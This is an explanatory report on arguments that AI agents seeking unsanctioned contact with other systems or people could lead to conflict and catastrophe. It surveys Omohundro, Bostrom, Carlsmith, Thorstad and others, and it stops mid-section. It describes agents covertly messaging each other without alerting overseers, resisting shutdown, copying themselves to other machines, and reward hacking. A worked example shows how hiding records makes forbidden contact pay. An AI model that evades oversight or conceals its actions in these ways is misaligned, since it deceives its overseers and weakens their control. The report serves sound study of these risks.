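# Why an AI that seeks contact with other systems or people could conflict with human interests

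## What the argument claims and the terms it uses

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions to achieve a goal, rather than only answering questions. Agents write software, search the web and operate other programs, and they exchange messages with people, other AI systems and machines as they work. Some researchers argue that capable agents will tend to seek certain resources, such as information and computing power, whatever their task. The argument about contact is that an agent will reach out to others because they can supply these resources, that people will sometimes want to stop it, and that a powerful enough agent could prevail over them, with catastrophic results. This reasoning comes from work on power-seeking by Steve Omohundro, Nick Bostrom and Joseph Carlsmith, who discuss contact only in passing.

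Suppose a company tests an agent on a difficult programming task and intends it to work alone. The agent cannot solve the task, but it finds that it can leave notes in a file store that another AI system also uses. Without permission, it leaves a note asking for help. Something similar happened at OpenAI in July 2026. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, describes in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) how agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another set up a message board, which began with a request for help on an impossible task.

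There seems to be little wrong with the agent asking for help. A new employee who asks a colleague is usually doing the right thing, and the note may do no harm. The company can still object, because it wanted to know what the agent could do unaided and the test no longer shows that. It is also mistaken about which systems the agent can affect, so any precaution that assumes an isolated agent may fail. The argument, however, depends mainly on the fact that the agent crossed a limit because the help on the other side was useful. If it treats limits in general this way, the possible harm depends largely on how important the next limit is and how capable the agent has become.

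### Agents, goals and "wants"

The philosopher Christian Tarsney describes agents, very roughly, as systems that have goals in the external world and beliefs about it, and that do whatever they believe will best achieve those goals. A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, is not much of an agent by itself. Tarsney explains in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) that it can become part of one when engineers build it into a larger program. A user states an objective in ordinary language, the model draws up a plan, the program carries it out, and feedback from the environment leads to revisions.

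In this report, a system "wants" or "seeks" an outcome if it reliably picks actions that it represents as leading there, whether or not it feels anything. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets a similar standard for what he calls agentic planning. A system meets it if it uses a model of the world to choose actions in pursuit of objectives, or works similarly enough that its behaviour can be predicted as if it did. MuZero, a program that learns a model of a game and uses it to plan its moves, meets this standard, but a thermostat does not, although people loosely say that it is "trying" to keep a room warm.

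The term in the older literature was "drives". Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, uses it for tendencies that a system will act on unless something explicitly contradicts them. Bostrom finds the word misleading because it suggests an inner pull that willpower may or may not resist. He points out that most people file a tax return, and that filing helps them with many of their other aims, but that nobody has a drive to do it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes the same point with a system that manages a company's supply chain, which could gather resources and keep its options open just because doing so makes the supply chain more efficient.

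The argument distinguishes a final goal, which a system pursues for its own sake, from an instrumental goal, which it pursues because it helps with something else. In the opening case, the agent's final goal might be to solve the programming task or to receive a passing score, and an observer may be unable to tell which. Help from another system is useful either way, so the observer can predict the request for help without knowing which goal the agent has.

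### The two theses behind the argument

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, generalized that kind of prediction into the instrumental convergence thesis. The thesis is that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same instrumental goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The instrumental goals he lists are survival, protecting one's final goals from alteration, better reasoning, better technology, and resources.

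Contact is not on the list. It enters as a means to the things that are: a person may have information, and a machine may have spare computing power. For information the gain has a standard measure, which Bostrom gives in a note:

Value of information = expected result of the best decision made with it − expected result of the best decision made without it.

If exactly one of two repairs will work and an agent has no idea which, it succeeds half the time by guessing. If a peer (another AI system, whether a copy or a different model) knows the answer and will share it truthfully, the agent succeeds every time, so the answer is worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 of a success. In the idealised model, the value of such an answer is never negative. Bostrom warns that the idealisation often fails, for instance where other agents can see what an agent knows, and information may not be worth the time or effort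 it takes to obtain. He also observes that an agent with reliable expert advice may need little knowledge of its own, which suggests that contact could replace self-improvement for some agents.

Bostrom's other claim, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve goals. A system could in principle be extremely good at all three and care only about counting the grains of sand on a particular beach. The thesis is about what is logically possible, not how likely anyone is to build such a system, and it equally allows for a highly intelligent agent that cares about human welfare. It matters to the argument because, if it is true, we can't assume that an agent clever enough to be dangerous would therefore be considerate.

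### Misalignment, reach and disempowerment

An agent is misaligned if it has or acts on goals that its makers did not intend and would not want. Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) compares several definitions. Richard Ngo and Adam Bales apply the word to goals that are undesirable from a human perspective, while Carlsmith applies it to unintended behaviour caused by a problem with the system's objectives. Both definitions include trivial cases. Thorstad points out that an agent that put slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, though this would be no cause for worry. Much of the later dispute is about how severe misalignment has to be before it is dangerous.

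Misalignment also differs from plain error. In Carlsmith's example, a system that tries to make money on the stock market and misjudges a share has the right objective but fails to achieve it. He contrasts this with a system that runs an electrical grid for two towns and, because its objectives are faulty, sends power to only one of them during certain storms. That system is misaligned and may do serious harm, but the harm is limited to what the grid controls. If it also broke into outside computers to calculate better ways of supplying that town, it would be extending its reach, meaning the machines, people and resources it can affect.

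Power is the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, and reach is one source of it. The most extreme outcome in the argument is disempowerment, in which humanity loses the ability to decide its own future. Carlsmith does not assume that humans should keep power in every circumstance. He wants to avoid disempowerment that AI systems impose after people have lost control of them.

### Four kinds of contact

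Contact here means any exchange that a system starts with a person, with another AI, or with a machine outside its assigned task setting. The strength of the argument depends on whom or what the system contacts.

People have knowledge, money and the authority to grant permissions, and they can refuse or raise the alarm. Omohundro imagines a robot whose only goal is to win chess games and notes that it would benefit from money to hire chess tutors. Hiring a tutor is an ordinary transaction that benefits both parties. But an agent could also deceive people to get what it needs, so a person's involvement is weak evidence that the contact is benign.

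Copies of an AI system are in some ways its easiest partners, since they share its abilities and perhaps its goals. Omohundro also sees them as insurance, because losing one copy matters less when many are running. He does not expect the copies to trust each other completely. Each would be more certain of its own commitment to its goals than of the others', so it would still want to preserve itself. Copies of one language model may also be working on different tasks for different users, and so have different objectives.

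A different AI may have skills or access that the first one lacks, and another company may have trained it to pursue different goals. The two would then need a reason to cooperate, such as trading favours or solving a shared problem. An agent might also build a new system to act on its behalf, which Omohundro calls a proxy.

When an agent contacts a machine that it could run on or use, there may be no one to persuade. A server grants or denies access without weighing the request, and the interests at stake are those of its owner, who may not know about the exchange. These kinds of contact can also overlap. In his talk *The Basic AI Drives* (2009), Omohundro predicted that a carelessly designed chess robot would try to break into other machines and copy itself. Contact with a machine would then be a way to produce peers.

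### Contact with and without permission

People want many kinds of contact from an agent. An agent makes sanctioned contact when it asks its user what an ambiguous instruction means or reports that a task is broken. In a similar case that Carlsmith gives, a system that meets a situation its designers never intended it to handle might shut down in a controlled way or ask the relevant humans for guidance. A designer who suppressed all contact would remove this safeguard along with the risk. The agents in the July 2026 incident could have alerted OpenAI to what was going on, but according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), only a handful of roughly 1,200 considered doing so, and none did.

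Unsanctioned contact is contact that the people responsible for a system have not allowed, even if the system is technically able to make it. For example, an agent that is allowed to download software from a shared store might also be able to leave messages there, but that ability does not show that anyone agreed to it. Cases are harder to judge when nobody thought to make a rule. Carlsmith meets the same difficulty with the word "unintended", since designers have no intentions about situations they never imagined. He suggests asking instead whether they would have wanted the behaviour. This test also works reasonably well for contact, although the people responsible for a system may disagree about the answer.

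The argument concerns only cases in which an agent believes that contact is forbidden or unwelcome and goes ahead because the contact is useful. An agent that lacks permission is not necessarily misaligned, since it may have misread its instructions and believed it was free to ask. That mistake is closer to the bad stock pick than to the faulty grid. Permitted contact can still be unsafe, since a user may authorise an exchange that harms someone else.

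### The argument in five steps

Each step below relies on the ones before it, so a critic who refutes any one of them has refuted the argument for catastrophe. The steps before the refuted one may still hold and describe a real, smaller problem.

1. Contact is useful for most goals. Other people, AIs and machines have information and resources that an agent lacks, and more of either usually improves its chances. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow disputes the broader claim on which this step leans: Tarsney reports that Gallow accepts some convergent instrumental goals but does not count power-seeking among them.

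2. A capable agent will therefore seek contact. The better it is at planning, the more likely it is to notice that help is available and to act on the fact. Thorstad disputes the "therefore", because agents have several goals at once and do not pursue everything that would serve one of them. A separate group of critics accepts that chatbots may express a wish for contact but traces it to the human writing on which they were trained.

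3. People will sometimes object. They may want to keep a test fair, protect private data, or limit what an unproven system can affect. Hardly anyone disputes this step.

4. The agent then has reason to get round them. If contact serves its goal and a person stands in the way, then evading that person serves the goal too, unless the agent also gives weight to the objection. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini offer grounds for doubt here, stressing, in Thorstad's summary, that language models show a high degree of moral understanding and are less prone to exploit a badly stated goal. Those who expect AI systems to trade with people say that an agent would often do better to strike a bargain. On the other side, METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or to appear to have done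 so.

5. A powerful enough agent would succeed, with catastrophic results. Tarsney sets out several routes from superhuman power-seeking to catastrophe: the loss of human control might itself be the catastrophe, the agent might use its power for a final goal that is ruinous for people, or it might harm them on the way to securing that power. METR's June report knew of no agent, outside artificial scenarios, that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power, though that is weak evidence about systems much more capable than those it examined. Thorstad disputes this step as well, on the ground that an agent may pursue power without pursuing it to the point of disempowering humanity.

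## The case that seeking contact leads to conflict

The argument for conflict starts from an agent that takes whatever action it expects to best serve its goal and gives no weight to anything else. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) used a chess-playing robot as his example because it seems harmless. He argued that the robot would be dangerous unless its makers designed it very carefully, and that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have the same tendencies.

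In Omohundro's 2013 version, the robot has a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a score. Its score depends on how many games it wins against good players. The robot compares actions by their expected score, which is the average score of their possible outcomes, weighted by likelihood. Suppose an engineer is about to unplug it. An unplugged robot wins no games, so almost any action that keeps the power on has a higher expected score. If the robot believes that the engineer will keep trying, stopping the engineer permanently also has a higher expected score, and Omohundro points out that nothing in the utility function counts against murder.

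*The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) later reduced the point about the off switch to a single sentence. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018), a blog post from a research project at Utrecht University, dismisses the idea, and an ordinary chess program gives some grounds for doubt. Such a program searches through legal moves on a board. It has no representation of a plug or an engineer, so it cannot prefer a future in which the engineer fails to unplug it. The argument applies only to an agent whose model of the world includes the people and machines around it, and which can act on them. An agent that writes software and sends messages is much closer to this than a chess program is.

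Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, uses an example to explain why we should expect such an agent to behave as if it had a utility function. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles, using up time and energy without improving its position by its own standards, and others can exploit it for money. By the expected utility theorem in economics, an agent is safe from this kind of exploitation only if it acts as though it were maximising some utility function. Omohundro expects a self-improving system to look for such weaknesses and remove them, including ones that no rival has yet found. Bostrom is more cautious, because an agent that does not expect to meet a clever bookmaker, or that refuses to bet, may lose little by leaving some of its beliefs inconsistent.

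### How the drives become reasons for contact

Omohundro's 2013 text groups the drives under self-protection, acquiring resources, efficiency and self-improvement. Most of these drives give an agent some reason to interact with the world outside its assigned setting, though Omohundro was not writing about contact.

An AI system that wants to survive has reason to seek out other machines, because damage usually happens in one place and the system can keep its data, copies or proxies in several. If each site has an independent 10% chance of being lost in a given year, the chance of losing every copy falls from 10% with one site to 0.1% with three. This calculation fails if one event can reach every site, such as an order from the owners to shut the system down. Copies therefore protect the system better if the owners do not know where they are, which gives it a reason to use machines that belong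 to someone else.

The need for resources can lead an AI to contact people as well as machines. The chess robot needs computing power and would benefit from money. When someone else holds what a system needs, Omohundro expects the system to try to get it "by trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder". He expects it to seek information by trading, spying, breaking in or using better sensors. The robot has no preference for trade in itself and compares the methods only by the resources they require and how likely they are to work. Omohundro also expects agents to prefer getting resources sooner, since they can then use them for longer and keep others from using them. This preference produces what he calls an exploration drive, which may lead an agent to probe the machines around it before it knows whether they hold anything useful.

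Efficiency is a weaker reason for an agent to seek contact. Good advice from outside can be valuable, because the agent only has to adopt a better method once to benefit from it for the rest of its life. But an agent that makes better use of what it has also needs less from others, so the drive for efficiency may reduce contact overall.

Omohundro argues that when designers try to block a system's drive to improve itself, the system will treat the barrier as a problem to solve if the change would serve its goals. If they deny it access to its own program, it might build another agent to carry out the computations it cannot perform itself. The designers might instead give it a kind of revulsion at altering its own code, but a proxy would get around that too. If he is right, contact with other agents would often be a way around limits unrelated to contact.

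One drive could instead discourage contact, because a system that wants to achieve its present goals has reason to protect them from other agents that may try to change them. Omohundro imagines a book-loving agent that takes a suggestion from a malicious arsonist and ends up burning books. An agent that understood this danger would be careful about whom it listened to, and might prefer reading a file to holding a conversation.

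To counteract these tendencies, Omohundro recommends building systems with cooperative goals and creating laws and enforcement like those that restrain people. The chess robot is dangerous partly because its makers left out such safeguards, so the example cannot show how hard it would be to add them.

### Whether contact is a convergent goal

Unlike the robot, which has one known goal, the agents covered by the instrumental convergence thesis may have goals we do not know. Bostrom calls an instrumental value convergent if attaining it would make an agent more likely to achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations.

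Contact is useful for a wide range of goals. An agent that wants to cure a disease and one that wants to count grains of sand could both use other people's information and computing power. But contact is useful in a narrower range of situations, because it helps only if others can provide something the agent lacks and the benefit outweighs the drawbacks. Current agents are mostly in that position, since they run on other people's machines and often depend on facts that other people hold. A superintelligence with no serious rivals, the most extreme agent Bostrom considers, might have little reason to ask anyone for anything. Contact is therefore a convergent goal for agents that still depend on others, and may stop being one as they become more powerful.

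Two of the five values on Bostrom's list, survival and the protection of final goals, affect contact in ways that Omohundro's drives do not make obvious. Software can move to another machine or copy itself exactly, so Bostrom thinks it need not care about any particular copy as long as something continues to pursue its goals. For such an agent, access to a second machine may matter as much as protecting the first. An agent will also usually resist changes to its final goals, but Bostrom allows for exceptions, one of which concerns dealing with others. An agent may miss out on good bargains if nobody trusts it to keep its word, so it could make keeping its commitments a final goal and let its partners verify the change. Seeking partners in this way could make it more trustworthy.

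Even a modest goal might not limit this behavior. Bostrom gives the example of an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use further resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but if checking has no downside for the agent and it has nothing better to do, it never has a reason to stop. Similarly, an agent that has finished its task could ask another system to confirm the answer, and then ask a third to confirm the confirmation. Even a small downside to each request would end the process, so the example depends on an agent that sees no downside to further action.

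### A worked example

The role of costs is easier to see with numbers. Suppose an agent has a 0.6 chance of completing a task alone and a 0.8 chance with outside help. The people in charge have forbidden it to seek help. If they discover the contact, which happens with probability *p*, they stop the agent and it fails. Its chance of success with contact is then:

(1 − *p*) × 0.8 + *p* × 0 = 0.8 × (1 − *p*)

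Contact pays when this is greater than 0.6, which means when *p* is below 0.25.

| Chance of discovery (*p*) | Success with contact | Change compared with working alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | +0.20 |
| 0.05 | 0.76 | +0.16 |
| 0.10 | 0.72 | +0.12 |
| 0.25 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 0.48 | −0.12 |

At a 10% chance of discovery, an agent that cares only about the task makes contact, because making contact is worth 0.72 and not making contact is worth 0.60. If the agent also objects to breaking the rule, and we can measure that objection on the same scale, where 1 is the value of certain success, then it declines when its objection to unsanctioned contact is greater than 0.12.

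The agent also gains by lowering *p*, the chance of discovery. Each percentage point reduction adds 0.008 to its chance of success, so hiding the contact helps it succeed, just as the help itself does. Hiding can also make contact worthwhile when it otherwise wouldn't be. If the chance of discovery is 0.4, the agent does better alone, but if it can delete the records and lower that chance to 0.1, it does better with contact. An agent that starts out wanting help with a programming task can therefore acquire a reason to deceive the people who assigned it the task.

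A moderate objection to breaking rules may not stop an agent that can hide its contact well. An agent that assigns contact a penalty of 0.15 declines when the chance of discovery is 10%, but accepts once that chance falls below 6.25%. Only a penalty above 0.20 prevents contact however well the agent can hide. The agent may also object to hiding, which would add a penalty for concealment and weaken the argument.

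The difficulty of the task matters even more. If the agent has only a 0.1 chance of succeeding alone, and help still raises this to 0.8, contact improves its chance of success as long as the chance of discovery is below 87.5%. At a 10% chance of discovery, the agent would need to assign contact a penalty above 0.62 to decline, about five times as much as before. An objection strong enough to keep an agent within its limits on ordinary work may therefore be too weak on a task it can barely do. If the task is impossible without help, contact improves the agent's chance of success whenever it has any chance of escaping discovery.

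The people in charge can also change the calculation by watching more closely, which raises *p*, or by letting the agent ask for help openly. Suppose they agree to a request with probability *g*, and a refusal only leaves the agent working alone. If it asks, its chance of success is 0.6 + 0.2*g*, which is better than secret contact at a 10% chance of discovery whenever *g* is above 0.6. This holds only if asking does not make people more watchful and so spoil the option of secret contact.

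These figures are invented, so they cannot show how reluctant a real agent is to break rules. They do show that the case for conflict depends on this reluctance being small compared with the gain. Thorstad objects that agents have several goals at once, which amounts to saying that the reluctance may be large.

### How people become an obstacle

In the example, people matter to the agent because they can stop it. An article in Scientific American makes the same point with a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee. The robot cannot fetch coffee if it is shut down, so it has a strong incentive to disable its off switch, or even to kill anyone who might interfere. As with the chess robot, this follows only if fetching coffee is the robot's only goal.

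People can also change an agent's goals. Omohundro expects the chess robot to resist an engineer who wants it to play checkers too, since it would then play less chess. An agent caught making forbidden contact could fail at its task and also be retrained. It might therefore hide even a harmless exchange, because its makers could still conclude from it that its goals needed correcting.

AI systems could also come into conflict with people over resources. Bostrom notes that humans might be a threat to a superintelligence and "certainly constitute physical resources". Long before that extreme, people and agents may want the same computing power or money, and an agent can gain by keeping a resource from people even if it has no use for it. Carlsmith describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI systems to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world of movable blocks and ramps. OpenAI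 rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight. They learned to lock away a ramp that was of no direct use to them, because the seekers would otherwise use it to get over their walls. The experiment supports the claim that simple goals can lead systems to fight over resources, but little more. As Carlsmith acknowledges, it isn't clear how much planning these systems did, and nobody was trying to discourage the behaviour.

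People who have built one capable agent can build another, and this may be the most serious problem from the first agent's point of view. A second system with equal ability and different goals could compete with it everywhere. Bostrom says the possibility of powerful rivals complicates an agent's reasons in ways nobody fully understands. The agent might act early to prevent a rival from appearing, or become more cautious and look for an ally.

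None of this requires the agent to dislike people. It could cooperate with them for years because cooperation worked best, but Bostrom warns against relying on that. If an agent wants only to calculate the digits of pi, it will stop cooperating as soon as it expects to calculate more of them by destroying humanity. On a smaller scale, the agent in the worked example works alone while the chance of discovery is 0.4 and makes contact when the chance falls to 0.1, although its goals haven't changed. Its makers could therefore learn little from its earlier good conduct about how it would behave unobserved.

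Carlsmith contrasts an agent that has a reason to stay in operation with an ordinary accident such as nuclear contamination. Contamination is hard to clean up, but it does not try to spread or to defeat the people containing it, and such an agent might do both. Carlsmith's later work on the incentives of AI systems takes up the separate question of whether the agent would fight people rather than bargain with them.

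### From power-seeking to catastrophe

An agent with reasons to hide from people and work around them is still far from able to disempower humanity. Carlsmith's 2021 report sets out what else would have to be true, focusing on systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as hacking, persuasion or scientific research. They make plans using a model of the world. They also have strategic awareness, which ordinary chess programs lack: their world models represent with reasonable accuracy the effects of gaining or keeping power.

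The table lists his six premises in shortened form, with the probabilities he gave them in 2021. The figure for disempowerment comes from *AI probability trees*, a post on the forum LessWrong that summarizes the report.

| Premise | Probability if the premises above it are true | Probability of everything so far |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070 it becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
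| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do great harm, for example over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
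| That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces what humanity's future could be worth | over 90% (implied by his total) | about 5% |

The probabilities in the middle column are conditional. The 65% for harmful power-seeking applies only to futures in which people can build these systems, have strong reasons to, and find safe ones much harder to make. Carlsmith gave those futures a combined 21% chance, which puts the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster by this route at about 14% (65% of 21%). Using conditional figures matters because the premises may tend to be true together. When safe systems are very hard to build, for example, more unsafe ones end up in use. Multiplying the separate chances as though they were unrelated would make the total too low.

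Seeking contact is mainly relevant to the premise about harmful power-seeking. Carlsmith's examples of what a system might do to seek power include gaining unauthorised sources of information or channels of influence, coordinating illicitly with other AI systems, impersonating humans and getting people to do things for it. Each of these could begin with a message that the system was not supposed to send. Most such messages would cause far less than a trillion dollars of damage, and much more would have to go wrong before humanity lost power. Evidence that agents make unsanctioned contact is therefore relevant to one part of the argument, but it leaves most of the premise about disempowerment open.

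Carlsmith expects misaligned systems of this kind to have reasons to seek power by default, but he says his abstractions might mislead at this step. He can imagine an agent that plans towards a faulty goal but never considers plans that involve gaining power. Training might produce such agents, since it would presumably select strongly against any power-seeking that the trainers could see. But the agent would need to model the world well while repeatedly ignoring how useful power would be, which he calls "a delicate dance". If trainers penalise only the contact they discover, the agent in the worked example can also avoid the penalty by lowering the chance of discovery instead of giving up contact, and the penalty does not distinguish between the two.

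Carlsmith also considers the objection that not all intelligent humans are greedy for power. He answers that this depends on how easily they can get it. Few people try to start a billion-dollar company, because the effort is rarely worth it, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. By this reasoning, an agent that shows no interest in other systems while they are hard to reach may behave differently when it can reach them with a single command. Carlsmith grants that ethical constraints also hold people back, and the cheque example does not test those, since collecting it harms nobody.

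### How much weight the estimates can bear

Carlsmith's numbers are now mainly of historical interest. He estimated about 5% in April 2021 and raised the total to more than 10% in May 2022. He did not replace the separate figures in the report, and *AI probability trees* notes that he no longer fully endorses them. The premises have lasted better. Thorstad takes his wording of them from a version that Carlsmith published in 2025, which still uses 2070 as the deadline.

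Someone who now regards the first two premises as settled can replace 65% and 80% with 100%, which raises the total to about 10%. Even that may be too low by Carlsmith's own reasoning, because he remarked that fifty years is a long time to make progress on alignment, and systems that arrive early leave less time. On the other hand, someone who thinks alignment will probably be manageable can halve the 40% for that premise, which halves the total.

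Carlsmith also warned that his method could make the estimate too low. People may set the probabilities of later premises too low because they find it hard to imagine fully that the earlier ones have come true. They are also reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so dividing an argument into more steps tends to produce a smaller number. Six premises at 90% each give 53%, and ten give 35%. Catastrophe could also happen without one of the premises being true, so Carlsmith regards his total as a lower bound for catastrophes of this general type. But he also saw reasons the estimate might be too high. The scenario seemed to him a very specific way for the future to go, and visions of that kind are generally wrong. Most of the people he discussed it with were also already worried about AI.

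*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) matches its claims to Carlsmith's premises. It lists situational awareness among the preconditions, meaning that some systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. This matters for contact because an agent that can tell a test from ordinary use can better estimate its chance of being discovered. Other work has tried to replace the informal reasoning about power with mathematical proofs, but these concern the usefulness of power and do not supply probabilities for the whole argument.

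### The stronger claim of Yudkowsky and Soares

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, has objected to dividing the risk into steps that must all go wrong. It may be more natural to list the things that must all go right. If a good outcome requires success at four separate problems, and each success has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance of a good outcome is 41% and the risk is 59%. This method is no more neutral than Carlsmith's, since each problem added to the list raises the estimated risk. In an appendix, Carlsmith tried to guard against such effects by restating his argument in positive terms and with fewer premises.

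Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, go much further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence, an AI that surpasses humans at almost every mental task, with methods like today's, everyone on Earth will die. They do not claim to know when this would happen. They conclude that governments should prevent anyone from building such a system.

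Their first main reason is that nobody chooses or fully understands the goals an AI ends up pursuing. Engineers adjust an enormous number of internal numbers until the system performs well, rather than writing goals into it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which favoured ancestors who sought out energy-rich food but produced descendants who invented sweeteners with almost no energy in them. They expect a superintelligence's goals to be just as loosely connected with its training, and think that the best possible future by its standards would almost certainly not include us.

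The second is that people would lose any contest with it. They think we can be confident of this without knowing how it would happen, just as a beginner who plays a chess champion can predict defeat but not the moves. Much of the book is a story about a fictional AI, Sable, that escapes from its developer and obtains money, computing power and human helpers. Sable gains its foothold through contact, since it begins with few ways to act on the physical world.

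In terms of the worked example, Yudkowsky and Soares expect an agent that has no lasting objection to unsanctioned contact and can bring the chance of discovery close to zero. If both are true, conflict follows easily. They disagree with Carlsmith partly because he has different systems in mind, which need only outperform humans at some important tasks. But they are also much more confident that alignment will fail, and they rely heavily on the comparison with evolution to argue this. The comparison shows that a process can select for one thing and produce creatures that want another, but not that this is nearly inevitable when the people running the process can examine the results and change it. Carlsmith similarly notes that chimpanzees, whose fate now depends on humans, did nothing to steer human evolution, while people will control many aspects of how they build AI. He leaves open whether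 this control will be enough.

### Peers beyond Earth

Yudkowsky has also defended a more speculative concern, that an AI might be influenced by superintelligences elsewhere in the universe just by thinking about them. This is not contact in the ordinary sense, since no message need pass between them. To predict a hostile superintelligence in detail, an AI might have to simulate it, and the simulated mind might then affect the real world. The AI might also conclude that such a being was simulating it, and start doing what it thought the simulator wanted, including in response to threats. Bostrom likewise mentions that a superintelligence might take seriously the possibility that it lives in a simulation, and that this could give it new instrumental reasons for acting. There is also a moral concern that a detailed enough model of an alien civilisation might contain beings that can suffer.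 The proposed precaution is to build early systems that do not think about aliens at all, on the ground that no known task requires it. The AI researcher Paul Christiano finds the concern unconvincing, and fears that raising ideas this strange without much stronger support will make people dismiss better-founded warnings. Yudkowsky agrees that it would not be among the first dangers he would explain to people who already have trouble taking the subject seriously, but he thinks it could matter for an AI whose designers had limited what it wants but left it a great deal of computing power.

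## The case that usefulness does not make catastrophe likely

Several philosophers accept that power and outside help are useful for many goals but deny that this makes a catastrophe likely. They ask how far an agent would go to get what is useful to it, and what else it cares about. Thorstad makes the most detailed case. He begins by separating two claims in Bostrom's definition of instrumental convergence, that certain things would help agents achieve their goals and that agents are likely to pursue those things. He then adds a third, much stronger claim, which he thinks the argument for catastrophe needs. He writes about power, but the claims apply equally well to contact.

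| Claim | Applied to power | Applied to contact |
|---|---|---|
| Goal Realization | Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals | Contact would help agents achieve a wide range of goals |
| Goal Pursuit | A wide range of agents are likely to pursue power | A wide range of agents are likely to make contact |
| Catastrophic Goal Pursuit | A wide range of agents are likely to pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity | A wide range of agents are likely to make contact at any cost to people, including that one |

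Thorstad uses himself as an example to show how the first claim can be true and the others false. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He might occasionally compromise on these values, but he would not abandon them for a large gain. Most people pursue some money, few would rob a bank to get it, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Thorstad thinks so few people try to rule the world partly because most find the prospect unappealing, and not only because they expect to fail.

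Thorstad's example shows that an agent won't necessarily pursue something just because it would be useful. But the example is a person who already has scruples, so it can't show that AI systems have them.

The three claims also need different evidence. If many agents leave forbidden notes for one another, that supports Goal Pursuit for contact, but it is only weak evidence about whether they would continue if they knew the contact would seriously harm people.

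In *Defending Alignment*, the researcher Rory Svarc makes a similar objection to a paper by Cappelen and colleagues, who argue that powerful AI systems would destroy humanity. Svarc points out that a father needs some money and influence to look after his children, but this does not mean he is always better off pursuing more. Svarc also compares AI systems with nation-states, which plan for the long term, favour some people over others and come into conflict. These facts alone do not lead us to expect states to destroy humanity. We would also need a mechanism, such as nuclear weapons and the psychology of the people who control them. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because states do have nuclear weapons, and the people who run states mostly want humanity to survive, while it is disputed whether powerful AI systems would want that too.

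### How misaligned an agent would have to be

Someone might answer Thorstad with what he calls the argument from misalignment, which says that AI systems will lack human scruples because they will be misaligned. The argument assumes that people will soon deploy many misaligned agents and that such agents would probably pursue some things to a catastrophic degree. If even slightly too much enthusiasm for green tea counts as misalignment, the first premise is easy to accept but the second is implausible. Thorstad suggests two stronger notions of misalignment that would make the second premise more believable.

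Catastrophic underweighting means that an agent treats some kinds of human disempowerment as much less bad than it should. In rapid swamping, the agent values some other goal so highly that an achievable amount of it would outweigh the badness of disempowering humanity.

Suppose an agent's makers want it to count the disempowerment of humanity as a loss of 1,000,000 points. An agent that counts it as a loss of only 10 points would accept it for any gain above 10. Another agent counts the full loss but also gains one point for each digit of pi it calculates. If taking over the world's computers would let it calculate ten million more digits, the gain would be ten times the loss.

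Rapid swamping can start from a small error. Suppose the green tea agent overvalues each cup by a thousandth of a point, no matter how many cups there already are. Once it can bring about more than a billion extra cups, the error alone outweighs a loss of 1,000,000 points. The same flaw would be harmless in an agent that could influence only one café, or in a powerful agent that put a low enough limit on the total value of tea. The harm from a given misalignment therefore depends partly on the agent's reach, so slight misalignment is harder to dismiss than the green tea example suggests.

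Unsanctioned contact requires much less misalignment than either of Thorstad's notions does. In the earlier worked example, even an agent that strongly objected to breaking the rule made contact when it could barely do the task alone. Such an agent might be far from willing to disempower humanity to get the same help.

Thorstad discusses two ways training can go wrong. One is reward mis-specification, in which developers reward something that only roughly matches what they want. In one experiment, a system rewarded for keeping the number of visibly dry tomatoes low learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. The other is goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns a goal that works in training but not elsewhere. One agent learned to open chests with keys, but it also learned to treat the keys as a goal. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

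Svarc discusses a case of misgeneralization that involves contact. A language model learned to evaluate algebraic expressions after asking the user for any missing numbers. When no numbers were missing, it still asked an unnecessary question before answering. This habit was unintended but harmless. Shah and colleagues, who reported the case, designed many of their examples to produce misgeneralization, and warned that these examples reveal little about how often it happens in practice.

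Thorstad accepts that such faults will occur and sometimes go unnoticed. He denies that any known case comes close to being severe enough for a catastrophe, and he expects misgeneralization to become rarer as systems learn from a wider range of situations. But the mildness of these cases is weak evidence about more capable systems, because an agent confined to a small simulated garden can't do much damage whatever its goals are.

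### Understanding morality and acting on it

The AI researcher Stuart Russell gives a more alarming example of a badly specified goal. He imagines that people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks it has given everyone tumours, because this is the fastest way to run medical trials.

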